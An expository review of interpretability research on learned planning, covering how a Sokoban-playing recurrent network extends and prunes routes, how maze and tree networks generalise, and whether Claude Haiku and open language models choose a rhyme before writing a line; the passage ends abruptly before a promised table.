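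This mechanism partly explains how the network evaluates routes, which the decoded arrows had left unclear. A wall weakens a route that leads into it, even when the wall is many squares from the box. An earlier maze network from the same line of research did something similar. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post, describes how negative values fill each dead end and spread to the next junction, where they continue only if every branch leading into it is also negative.

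### How one route beats another

When a box has two workable routes, the network selects one through what Taufeeque and colleagues call a winner-takes-all mechanism. The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square until only the strongest remains active. Long-term channels are exempt, so the network can store a later push on a square that another box will use first.

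The researchers tested the mechanism on a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both were active at first, and the slightly stronger one soon shut down the other. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

A route's strength depends mostly on how soon it connects. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and one 7. When both had two squares left to fill, the network chose the longer route, because its last squares lay in a straight line and it arrived with a higher value. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter still had two, the network chose the shorter one. The network usually takes the shortest route only because short routes usually connect first.

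### Two routes on a small grid

A small example shows how these parts work together. Eight floor squares surround a single wall, and the squares are numbered like a telephone keypad, with the wall on 5. The box is on 1 and the target is on 9. The floor above and to the left of this grid is open, so the agent can get behind the box. The box can reach the target by going down through 4 and 7 and then right through 8, or by going right through 2 and 3 and then down through 6.

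The numbers in this example are invented, and the rules are much simpler than the network's. An extension passes on 0.8 of a value when it goes straight and 0.4 when it turns.

| Down-first route | Right-first route | From the encoder | After one extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1, down | Square 1, right | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square 4, down | Square 2, right | 0 | 0.40 |
| Square 7, right | Square 3, down | 0 | 0.40 |
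| Square 8, right | Square 6, down | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Square 4 gets its 0.40 from the box's end of the route (0.8 × 0.50), and square 7 gets its 0.40 from the target's end. The two segments now meet at the corner, and the other route's segments also meet. The forward kernel also pushes 0.40 from square 8 onto the target, where a stop signal of −0.40 cancels it.

The box can't go both ways, so the two directions on square 1 compete. In each round, every direction strengthens itself and subtracts its rival:

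new down = 2.0 × down − right

new right = 1.8 × right − down

The slightly larger multiplier for "down" copies a difference in the real network's weights, which broke the tie in favour of going down.

| Round | Down on square 1 | Right on square 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

The value for "right" is now negative, so the forward kernel passes 0.8 × −0.20 = −0.16 to square 2, whose value falls from 0.40 to 0.24. The rest of the losing route fades in the same way. Without the subtraction, the two values would be 1.0 and 0.9 after one round, and both routes would remain, as they did when the researchers removed the connecting kernels. In the real level, the network had settled on the direction at the box by the end of its second step.

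If there is also a wall on square 8, the forward segment reaches square 4 with 0.40 and turns right at square 7 with 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16. The wall adds −1.00 there, leaving −0.84. The turn kernel passes 0.4 × −0.84 = −0.34 back to square 4, and after two rounds of this the value on square 4 has dropped from 0.40 to −0.28. The straight kernel then passes 0.8 × −0.28 = −0.22 back to square 1, where "down" falls to 0.28 while "right" stays at 0.50. In the next round of competition "down" becomes 0.06 and "right" becomes 0.62, so the box goes right. The general rules for passing values on produce this result without a specific rule about a wall on square 8.

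### Do the path channels control behaviour?

Taufeeque and colleagues tested which channels hold the plan from one move to the next by replacing a group's stored values with those the network would compute from the previous board, starting with an empty memory. On medium levels, replacing the values in all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while replacing those in the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the gap, since replacing the values in 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%. Most of what the network remembers is therefore in the path channels, but the 10.5% drop from the other channels is not negligible. Some of the unlabelled channels seem to matter more on difficult levels.

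The researchers also edited the channels according to their labels to make the agent take a different action than it was about to. They tried this on 10,000 moves and counted a success if they could produce any of the alternative actions.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement channels together | 88.1% |
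| Box movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent movement channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The scores near 100% are unsurprising, because the next-action channels come just before the output. They copy the agent's next move from the movement channels, spread it over the board and pass it to the final layers. The 88.1% is better evidence, because the movement channels hold the whole route and affect the action only through the next-action channels. The agent's channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent walks without pushing a box, and the test also included other moves.

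The last two rows come from the probes that Taufeeque and colleagues trained for the 2024 study. Their newer work notes that some of these probes do affect the agent's behaviour, but that editing the channels by their labels works better. For the agent's movement, the success rate rises from 20.7% to 53.2%, perhaps because the earlier probe relied partly on numbers that don't affect the network's actions. For boxes, it rises by less than four percentage points, which is within the margins of error of about two points on each figure, so the earlier box probe was already nearly as effective as the channels.

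Taufeeque and colleagues analysed only one network. They are fairly confident that any DRC of the same size trained on Sokoban by reward alone would learn the same method, because networks trained independently for several studies perform about equally well and all benefit from extra time. They say they can't prove it. The evidence is indirect, since different methods could produce the same behaviour. A network of another design, or one trained on another game, might work quite differently.

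### Compared with textbook bidirectional search

Bidirectional search is a standard way to find a path. It searches forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. With three choices at every position and a goal ten moves away, a forward search may have to examine 3¹⁰ = 59,049 positions, while two searches of five moves each examine about 2 × 3⁵ = 486.

The network has something like each of the four things that Taufeeque and colleagues say a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model (which gives the state that each action leads to), a way to choose what to explore next, and a way to choose between the resulting plans.

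| Component | Textbook search | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| State | One record of the whole position, including every box | Separate values for each square, with each box's route handled on its own |
| Transition model | The complete rules of the game | Kernels for how a push changes a box's position, with stop signals at obstacles |
| What to explore next | An explicit rule, such as nearest first | Straight before turning, plus heuristics that nobody has explained |
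| Dropping a failed path | Return to a recorded junction | Negative values spread back along the path |
| Choosing a plan | Compare the total cost of complete paths | The strongest direction on each square wins |

The largest difference is that each position in a search over positions includes all four boxes, so a program can detect that pushing one box will block another, while the network extends a route for each box separately. Extending and pruning a single box's route doesn't explain how the network solves Bush and colleagues' corridor levels, which are hard because two boxes conflict. Taufeeque and colleagues mention heuristics for avoiding deadlocks but have not worked them out. They also can't explain how the network decides when to switch boxes, which it sometimes does to save walking.

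Some of the network's choices look arbitrary. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, can change which plan the network selects, regardless of which plan is better. Routes also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. The values weaken with distance, which causes failures on boards as large as 40 by 40.

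The textbook algorithm is guaranteed to find a shortest path if it runs with the right stopping rule, but the network is not, as the experiment with the 13-square route showed. The network also chooses between routes locally, by comparing the strengths of directions on a square. Those strengths reflect obstacles and how quickly the segments joined, not a prediction of whether the whole level will be solved.

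Whether this counts as search depends on how much comparison the word requires. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say an algorithm must consider many plans to count as search. For a single box, the network can hold two routes at once, weaken one that fails and keep the stronger, which is a limited form of search. This goes beyond look-ahead along one line of play, and beyond the 2024 study, which found no sign that the network generated several plans and compared them.

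The published claims have become more cautious. The 2025 version claimed a transition model and a value function (a measure of how good a plan is), and called the network a mesa-optimizer. The abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), describes "part of a learned transition model" and a "planning-like algorithm", and doesn't mention a value function. The newer wording fits the evidence better, because the kernels capture how a box moves when the agent pushes it, but a full model of Sokoban would also have to cover how boxes block each other.

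## Does learned planning carry over to new mazes, larger boards and other networks?

The Sokoban network applies its kernels in the same way at every square, so the procedure that extends and prunes routes could in principle run on any board. If it does, that is good evidence that the procedure is general. Failure would be weaker evidence that it isn't, because the graph-searching networks of Saparov and colleagues (2024) also failed beyond their training distances. Success doesn't always prove that a network is searching, because a simple rule can keep working in very large mazes.

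Whether learned planning carries over depends largely on what the tester changes. A larger level needs more of the same computation. A level with a different structure, such as one with loops, may need a step that training never required. Training a different kind of network, or training on another game, starts again from random weights, so it tests whether planning tends to emerge at all.

### Larger Sokoban boards

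The DRC's recurrent layers accept a board of any size, but the final layers that turn activations into a move work only on 10-by-10 levels, the size it was trained on (8 by 8 squares inside an outer wall). In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final layers with probes that read the next move at each square and pooled the results over the board. This readout agreed with the original layers about 78% of the time on medium levels. They then ran the network on a public collection of Sokoban levels, with a limit of 1,000 steps.

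| Size of level | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the training size | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest levels the network solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels, which it could not have achieved by memorising layouts. The falling success rate is harder to interpret, because larger levels may be harder in other ways and the readout also makes mistakes.

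A cleaner test used zig-zag levels, which are simple but require a long route. The network solved them up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16 and above, no matter how many idle steps it had. If long routes only needed more time to draw, the extra steps would have helped.

In their later study, Taufeeque and colleagues attribute these failures to the route's signal fading with distance. In the small-grid example, which uses invented numbers, a straight extension passes on 0.8 of a value. That example illustrates how quickly the signal fades and what multiplying the weights would do.

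| Weights multiplied by | Passed on per square | Left after 10 squares | Left after 30 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as trained) | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| 1.4 | 1.12 | 3.1 | 30 |

The researchers multiplied the weights of the kernels that update the network's memory from one tick to the next. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of the level they had used to study backtracking. The unedited network could solve that level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30.

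The paper is inconsistent about the 40-by-40 result. Its main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix credits the success to 1.2 and shows the network at 1.4 stuck in a loop, unable to backtrack, with activations elsewhere changing chaotically. The appendix is more detailed and makes more sense, since a signal that grows as it spreads is hard to erase. (The real network caps its values, so they would not reach 30.)

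Multiplying weights by one number adds no information about how to solve a maze, so the network must already have had the procedure for long routes. Training had fitted the procedure's strength to short distances. This is good evidence that the network's method is general, but also that the trained network doesn't generalise to boards of this size, since people had to find and correct the fault. The edited network still fails in the same way on much larger levels, and a bigger factor makes it worse at abandoning a bad route. A textbook search program needs more time and memory on a larger board, but it has no such setting to adjust, and its record of a route doesn't fade with distance.

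### Extra boxes, a missing agent and moving walls

Guez and colleagues showed that DRC networks trained on levels with four boxes could solve levels with more. Bush and colleagues decoded the routes in hand-made levels with five and six boxes and found that the network formed connected routes there too. When they removed the agent from the board, so that no box could move, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets. In some of these levels it later lost the routes, and Bush and colleagues couldn't explain why.

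Kernels that start a segment at every box and every target would produce both results. The results therefore show that the network can draw routes in unfamiliar conditions, but not that it evaluates them. Changing the walls during play tests evaluation better, because the network then has to revise a route it has already drawn.

In five levels, the researchers added a wall across the planned route after the first step. The network found another route in all five. In five other levels, they removed a wall, which opened a shorter route. The network switched to it in three levels and kept the old route in two.

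Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. The mechanism in the previous section offers a more specific explanation. Adding a wall triggers the negative values that erase a route, but removing one triggers nothing, so the established route keeps suppressing the alternatives. A planner that kept comparing routes would respond to both changes. Ten hand-made levels are too few to show how often the network responds to either, but randomly adding and removing walls in a few thousand ordinary levels would be an easy way to measure this.

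### Mazes that are larger, and mazes with loops

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tests two networks that earlier researchers had presented as able to solve harder mazes by computing for longer. DT-Net is a recurrent network, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly. PI-Net is an implicit network, whose answer is defined as the state that further repetition would not change. Each has 0.78 million parameters and turns a picture of a maze into a picture of the path.

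Both had trained only on 9-by-9 mazes that had no loops and started at a dead end. Knutson and colleagues changed these properties one at a time and counted an answer as right only if it was a shortest valid path.

| Test mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9, as in training | 100% | 100% |
| Up to 99 by 99 | 100%, given 3,000 repetitions | Nearly perfect on smaller mazes, worse above 59 by 59 |
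| 9 by 9, start may have several exits | 72% | 94% |
| With loops | Falls steeply | Falls steeply |

DT-Net handled mazes with 121 times the area of those it trained on, but it failed to solve more than a quarter of small mazes when the start could have several exits. Running it for longer didn't help with these starts or with loops in the maze.

The failures on loops follow the pattern expected from dead-end filling, the method described in the previous section, which blocks off one dead end after another until only the path is left. In the six-room maze with the door from B to the exit closed, B is a dead end. Filling B makes A a dead end, and filling A leaves the route through C, D and E. If all the doors are open, the two routes form a loop and no room is a dead end, so the method fills nothing and returns both routes.

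DT-Net also returned whole loops as part of its answer. Its output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The match isn't complete because DT-Net, unlike dead-end filling, doesn't work for every start position. Knutson and colleagues conclude that it learned the method approximately, and they found no clear evidence of an algorithm in the many other models they trained.

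Dead-end filling solves loop-free mazes of any size without memorising them. It never compares routes, because a loop-free maze has only one. A network's success on larger mazes can therefore rule out memorisation without showing that the network searches. To test for search, the tester also has to identify and remove the regularities of the training mazes that made comparing routes unnecessary.

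When Knutson and colleagues retrained the networks with even a tiny share of looped mazes, the networks became much better at solving them. They suspect the networks had learned a different algorithm but couldn't identify it. The more varied training did not make the networks better at larger mazes.

### Small trees and their depth limit

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, traced a similar procedure in a six-layer transformer. The input was a shuffled list of the connections in a tree of 16 points, plus the top point (the root) and a goal at the end of a branch. The network had to name the points on the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

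The network works backwards from the goal. For each point, the first layer stores the point above it in the tree. Each later layer looks up the current point and copies the one above it, moving the search up one level. If the path runs from 7 to 3 to 12 to 5, where 5 is the goal, the second layer finds 12, the third finds 3 and the fourth finds 7. The path starts at 7, so the first move is to 3.

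To test this account, the researchers replaced the output of a layer's attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same point at the same height above the goal. If the head passes on only that point, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five connections, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

The network can climb at most five steps in a single climb because it uses one of its six layers to connect the points. For goals further away, it also climbs from several other points in parallel and joins the pieces. If that isn't enough, it uses a heuristic that checks whether the points directly below the current one are the ends of branches. Whether the answer comes from the step-by-step procedure or the heuristic therefore depends on the distance to the goal. A test that measures only accuracy could reflect either one, depending on the trees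 used.

This procedure doesn't compare alternatives either, because each point in a tree has only one point above it, so there is only one way to climb from the goal. It is look-ahead in the sense used here, but not search. The test trees had 16 points each, like the training trees, so the 99.7% result applies only to new trees of the same size.

The depth limit applies to a single forward pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a one-layer transformer that finds the path from goal to root by writing out one point at a time, attending at each step to the point above. Written steps can therefore replace layers in principle, but they did not fix the failures of Saparov and colleagues' networks on larger graphs, which have forks and so require actual search.

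Researchers have also studied whether maze-solving transformers build the map that a search would need. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues reconstructed an entire maze from the activations at a single token with only a linear probe. The input to such a network is a list of connections, so the network must have gathered the whole list in one place. A follow-up, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), used mazes of up to 7 by 7 squares. According to the summary in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), the networks' behaviour depends on this map, and they can handle more of its features being active at once than occurred in training. The map therefore transfers to unfamiliar mazes, but a network could combine it with a search, dead-end filling or a few heuristics.

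### Other networks and another game

Taufeeque and colleagues originally traced the weights of a single DRC. The version published at ICLR adds four more, trained from different random starting weights, and an automatic method for labelling their channels. All four developed short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend routes in both directions, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The labelling is rough, with an F1 of 74% for box and agent channels on the network that the researchers had labelled by hand. Still, the result is much better evidence that this design reliably learns this method in Sokoban than the earlier argument from similar performance.

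Bush and colleagues looked for the same arrows in networks of other designs, including a 24-block ResNet, which keeps no memory between moves and so has to plan from scratch at each move.

| Network | Game | Future moves readable | Steering with probe vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC, 1 layer run 9 times per move | Sokoban | Yes | Works, less well for boxes |
| DRC, 9 layers run once per move | Sokoban | Yes, in the later layers | Works with vectors four times as strong |
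| ResNet | Sokoban | Yes | Works with vectors four times as strong |
| DRC, 3 layers run 3 times per move | Mini PacMan | Only about 16 steps ahead | Not reported |

In the ResNet, the probes for box directions improved until about layer 10 and those for the agent's directions until about layer 16. This suggests that the network works out the box routes before the agent's path. In two of four published examples, it had a complete and correct plan by layer 10. Taufeeque and colleagues also report a plan that affects behaviour in their own ResNet. Nobody has traced the weights of either ResNet, so they may build their routes by another method.

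The evidence from Mini PacMan is much weaker. In this game the agent eats food in a 13-by-13 maze and avoids ghosts, unless it has just eaten a pill that lets it eat them. The probe that had worked in Sokoban found little. Bush and colleagues then tried other concepts and could decode which squares the agent would leave over the next 16 steps, though they couldn't tell whether the network also stored the directions. The decoded paths often led to a pill or an edible ghost and changed a lot from one moment to the next. Choosing a concept after others have failed makes a positive result easier to get, and without steering experiments there is no evidence that the network uses these paths.

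All of these networks apply the same small kernels across a grid, in games where the important interactions are all between neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### An experiment with shared corridors

The strongest evidence is for transfer to larger instances, in DT-Net's mazes and, within limits, in Sokoban. Transfer to different structures is inconsistent. The Sokoban network handles extra boxes and new walls but often misses a new opening, and DT-Net fails on mazes with loops. No experiment described here moved a trained planner to another game. The Sokoban result on blocked routes comes closest to showing search under new conditions, but a network that only repairs a single route when it is blocked would pass the same test.

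A better experiment would hold size constant and change how many routes the network has to compare. Researchers could train a recurrent network on small mazes with exactly one loop, where it has to find the shorter of two routes, and then test it on mazes of the same size with three loops. The loops should share corridors, so that the best way around one depends on the choice made at another. Otherwise, the network could solve them one at a time using a rule for a single loop.

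The shortest routes in the test mazes should be no longer than those in training, so that a fading signal can't explain a failure. The researchers should also train a second network directly on mazes with shared corridors. If that network fails too, the design can't solve such mazes, and the test can't show what the first network learned.

A network that extends all the routes and keeps the first to arrive should solve most of the new mazes from the start, and it should need more repetitions when the shortest route is longer. A network with a rule for single loops should choose badly no matter how long it runs. To test whether a network compares routes or only repairs broken ones, the researchers could let it settle on a route and then open a shorter one, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. A network that still has the alternatives available should switch to the shorter route, while one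 that only repairs broken routes should keep its original route.

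## Does Claude 3.5 Haiku pick its rhyme before it writes the line?

Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model at the time, often has candidate rhymes in its activations before it starts the line that will end in one of them. A Sokoban network loses reward when its first push ruins the level, so training rewards preparing later moves. Training scores a language model on one token at a time, so it is less obvious why such a model would prepare anything beyond the next word.

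### Why a next-token predictor might prepare later tokens

Training reduces the sum of the losses over all positions in a passage, where the loss at a token is low if the model gave that token a high probability:

total loss = loss at token 1 + loss at token 2 + … + loss at token *n*

When the model predicts token 20, its attention heads read the activations at earlier tokens. The loss at token 20 therefore depends partly on what the network computed at token 12, and training adjusts that computation to help predict token 20 as well as token 13.

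*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways a network could come to contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something that is useless for the next token but will help later. On the breadcrumbs account, it computes only what helps with the next token, which happens to help later too.

To measure pre-caching, they trained "myopic" models by blocking the gradient from the loss at later tokens to activations at earlier ones. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never shapes them to be useful later. The performance gap between an ordinary model and a myopic one therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

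The first experiment used an artificial task. At each position a small network receives a random number *x*. It usually has to return *x*, but with probability *p* it has to return the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten previous numbers. This is easy for a network that computes each sine when the number arrives and adds up the stored values later. The ordinary networks had losses (divided by *p*) between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic ones had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, hardly better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Ordinary training produced the stored sines even when *p* was 1% and about 90% of them were never used.

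The gap was much smaller on English text. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 on passages of 64 tokens. The last column below converts each loss into the probability that the model typically assigned to the right token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 3.8% |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 3.3% |
| Reads only the current token | 5.33 | 0.5% |

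The myopic model kept most of the benefit of earlier context, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. In the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between the myopic and ordinary versions grew with size, and Wu and colleagues no longer consider it negligible in the largest model.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favours the breadcrumbs explanation, in the language model Gemma 2. The features that looked most like pre-caching contributed less than others to predicting tokens up to five places ahead. But this result is an average over ordinary text, where planning may rarely help. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task. When models generated strings from a formal grammar, their early computation carried information mainly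 about the next few tokens, but in path-finding it also carried considerable information about much later tokens. Rhymed verse is a more promising place to look for planning than ordinary prose, because the last word of a line constrains the words before it.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word has both a forward and a backward effect. They require this because a probe could read several coming tokens from a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model plans nothing. One of their examples uses the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". If a representation of "accountant" at the word "is" makes the model write "accountant" two tokens later, that is forward planning. If it also makes the model write "an" instead of "a" before it, that is backward planning.

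One effect can occur without the other. A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model can predict the word "is" in between whichever city is the capital, so this would be forward planning only. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add that planning succeeds only if the words in between make the planned word more likely.

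Planning in this sense is compatible with the breadcrumbs hypothesis. At the word "is", representing "accountant" helps the model choose the next token, so a myopic model could learn to represent it. The same may hold in poetry. Poets write lines that lead up to a rhyme, so a good guess at the rhyme helps predict the words before it.

### How to build an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues looked for planning with attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from one prompt to one output. Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each usually responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the model using pieces that are easier to interpret.

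The transcoder imitates the feed-forward steps, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. It reads the activations entering a layer and converts them into a long list of features, most of which are zero. From these it predicts the output of the feed-forward step in that layer and in all later ones. Its training minimises

error in the predicted outputs + λ × penalty for active features

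where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, and many turn out to stand for something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme sound. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which perhaps a hundred are active at any token.

The researchers then run the model on one prompt and build a replacement model for that prompt alone. Features take the place of the feed-forward steps, while the attention weights stay fixed at their values from the original run. Error terms make up whatever the transcoder missed, so the output matches the original exactly. In this replacement the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

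link from *s* to *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

A feature's value is the sum of the links into it, and the feature is active only if that sum passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say rabbit" feature has a threshold of 1. It receives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a "rabbit" feature and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 from an "animal" feature, so it is active at 1.9. Without the "rabbit" feature, it would receive only 0.4 and stay off.

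Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A pruning program keeps the links that matter most for the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other points in the graph, which then explains a fifth less of the model's behaviour. The researchers group what remains by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so any mechanism it shows is a hypothesis about the original model until an intervention on that model confirms it. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features in Haiku itself with California features, it answered "Sacramento".

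### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Haiku can use these candidate features throughout the line, because attention can copy information from the line break to any later token. Just before the end of the line, they supported features that make the model say "rabbit".

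The researchers then changed the activations at the line break. To suppress a feature, they set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, a stronger change than setting it to zero. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, suppressing the rhyme sound instead made the line end in "jaguar", which is still an animal but doesn't rhyme.

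The researchers also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. This made "green" the likely last word when they did it at the line break, but had no effect on the ending when they did it at any other token. That is good evidence that the choice depends on this position, since a change that simply made the model more likely to say "green" should work at least as well near the end of the line.

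This is forward planning. Evidence for backward planning comes from tracing the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break helped activate comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison, and the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit".

### Twenty-five poems

To see whether this worked beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues added the "rabbit" or the "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems. The second line ended with the intended word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 isn't a whole number, the rate presumably covers both words, or 35 of 50 attempts. It may be slightly too high, as one of the lines that the paper presents as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

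The 70% figure measures how lines end, so it is evidence of forward planning. The published lines suggest that backward planning varies a lot. One poem's first line ends in "light", and Haiku's own second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which fits "green" from its first word. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the new line described the bot as trying "to be helpful and green". Almost any adjective could follow "and", so the earlier words do little to set up "green".

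The lines are also evidence about pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In the carrot poem, the lines ending in "rabbit" and "habit" both start with "His hunger was", so the planned word seems to have mattered only later, as in pre-caching. In the poem about light, the planned word changed the very next word, so representing it was useful at once, as in breadcrumbs. These are single lines, but they suggest that both accounts can apply to the same kind of feature.

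The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder lacks features for some words or Haiku doesn't always plan, and the method can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A destination without a route

Bush and colleagues defined a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and the arrows in their Sokoban network come close to that. The "rabbit" feature, by contrast, specifies only the word the line should end on. The experiments found no evidence that Haiku had already chosen "starving" or any other intermediate word at the line break. It appears to choose those words one at a time, influenced by the fixed target word.

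Haiku has several candidate endings active at once, which Lindsey and colleagues count as a sign of planning. This goes beyond looking ahead along a single continuation. But neither the graph nor the interventions show the network working out how good a line each candidate would give. Haiku may simply use the most strongly activated word, much as Leela's candidate moves seem to compete only at the output. There is evidence that Haiku generates candidates and acts on one, but little evidence on whether it evaluates them.

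### A newer Claude model

Anthropic has since tested planning in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the Jacobian lens, a tool that doesn't need a transcoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the lens, which assigns each vocabulary word a vector. The vector measures how much an activation raises the model's chance of producing that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts.

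After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Sonnet ended that line with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the "fight" and "light" components, Sonnet wrote "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, as it must if the model plans backward from the rhyme.

This is one couplet. Because the researchers made the exchange at every token, the experiment doesn't locate the plan at the line break, whereas the "green" experiment in Haiku did. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the whole line as changing, but only the last two words differ in the published example.

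According to the same summary, removing the most active of these word-linked components left Claude fluent but made its rhyming poetry worse than that of a much smaller, intact model. Its multi-step reasoning also fell to near zero and its summaries got worse, so the weaker poetry may reflect more than a loss of planning.

### How far the evidence reaches

The poetry result comes from a method that often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample. Without error terms, the replacement model is also a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method on an 18-layer research model, and its replacement predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match, but the replacement may still reach them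 in a different way.

Because the method fixes the attention weights, it traces what information moves between tokens but not why. In the poem, it doesn't explain why the network attends to the line break when it needs the rhyme. The interventions on Haiku itself are therefore the strongest evidence, especially the changed endings, which don't depend on anyone's interpretation of the graph.

Maar and colleagues object that the study rests on a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. Anthropic has since released tools for tracing circuits in open models, and researchers have used these tools and simpler steering methods to look for planned rhymes in them. This work can show whether other models plan their rhymes, but checking the result in Haiku requires access to its activations.

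## Do open language models plan ahead for a rhyme or an answer?

Anyone can download an open language model's weights, then read and change its activations. Three groups have looked in such models for the kind of planning that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in 2026 they published conclusions that seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning (planning that a model doesn't write down) universal, and report it in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 models do little planning when they complete couplets. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found that only Gemma-3-27B relies on rhyme information at the line break, the token where Haiku represents its candidate rhymes.

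All three groups tested Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the choice of models can't explain the conflict. But the groups ran different tests, and a model can pass one and fail another.

### One couplet and three tests

Maar and colleagues prompted Gemma2 9B, an open model from Google, with the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". The model tends to follow it with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers steered it at the line break towards words that rhyme with "rain", it favoured "sun and rain" over "every trick". This couplet is only an illustration, because nobody has run all three tests on it.

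Steering the rhyme word means changing the activations at "brick" to resemble those of a word that rhymes with "rain". If the second line then ends in "rain", its ending depends on information at "brick".

Steering at the line break changes the activations at that token but not at "brick". If the second line then ends in "rain", which doesn't rhyme with "brick", the model takes its rhyme from the line break.

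To test whether steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, the researcher takes a line the model wrote under steering, removes the preceding line and the last word, and has the model complete what remains, such as "And stood for years, enduring sun and". If the model often adds "rain", the line leads up to the new rhyme. If steering had changed only the rhyme, giving "And stood for years, enduring every rain", the model would rarely guess "rain" after "enduring every".

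The table shows how four imaginary models would do.

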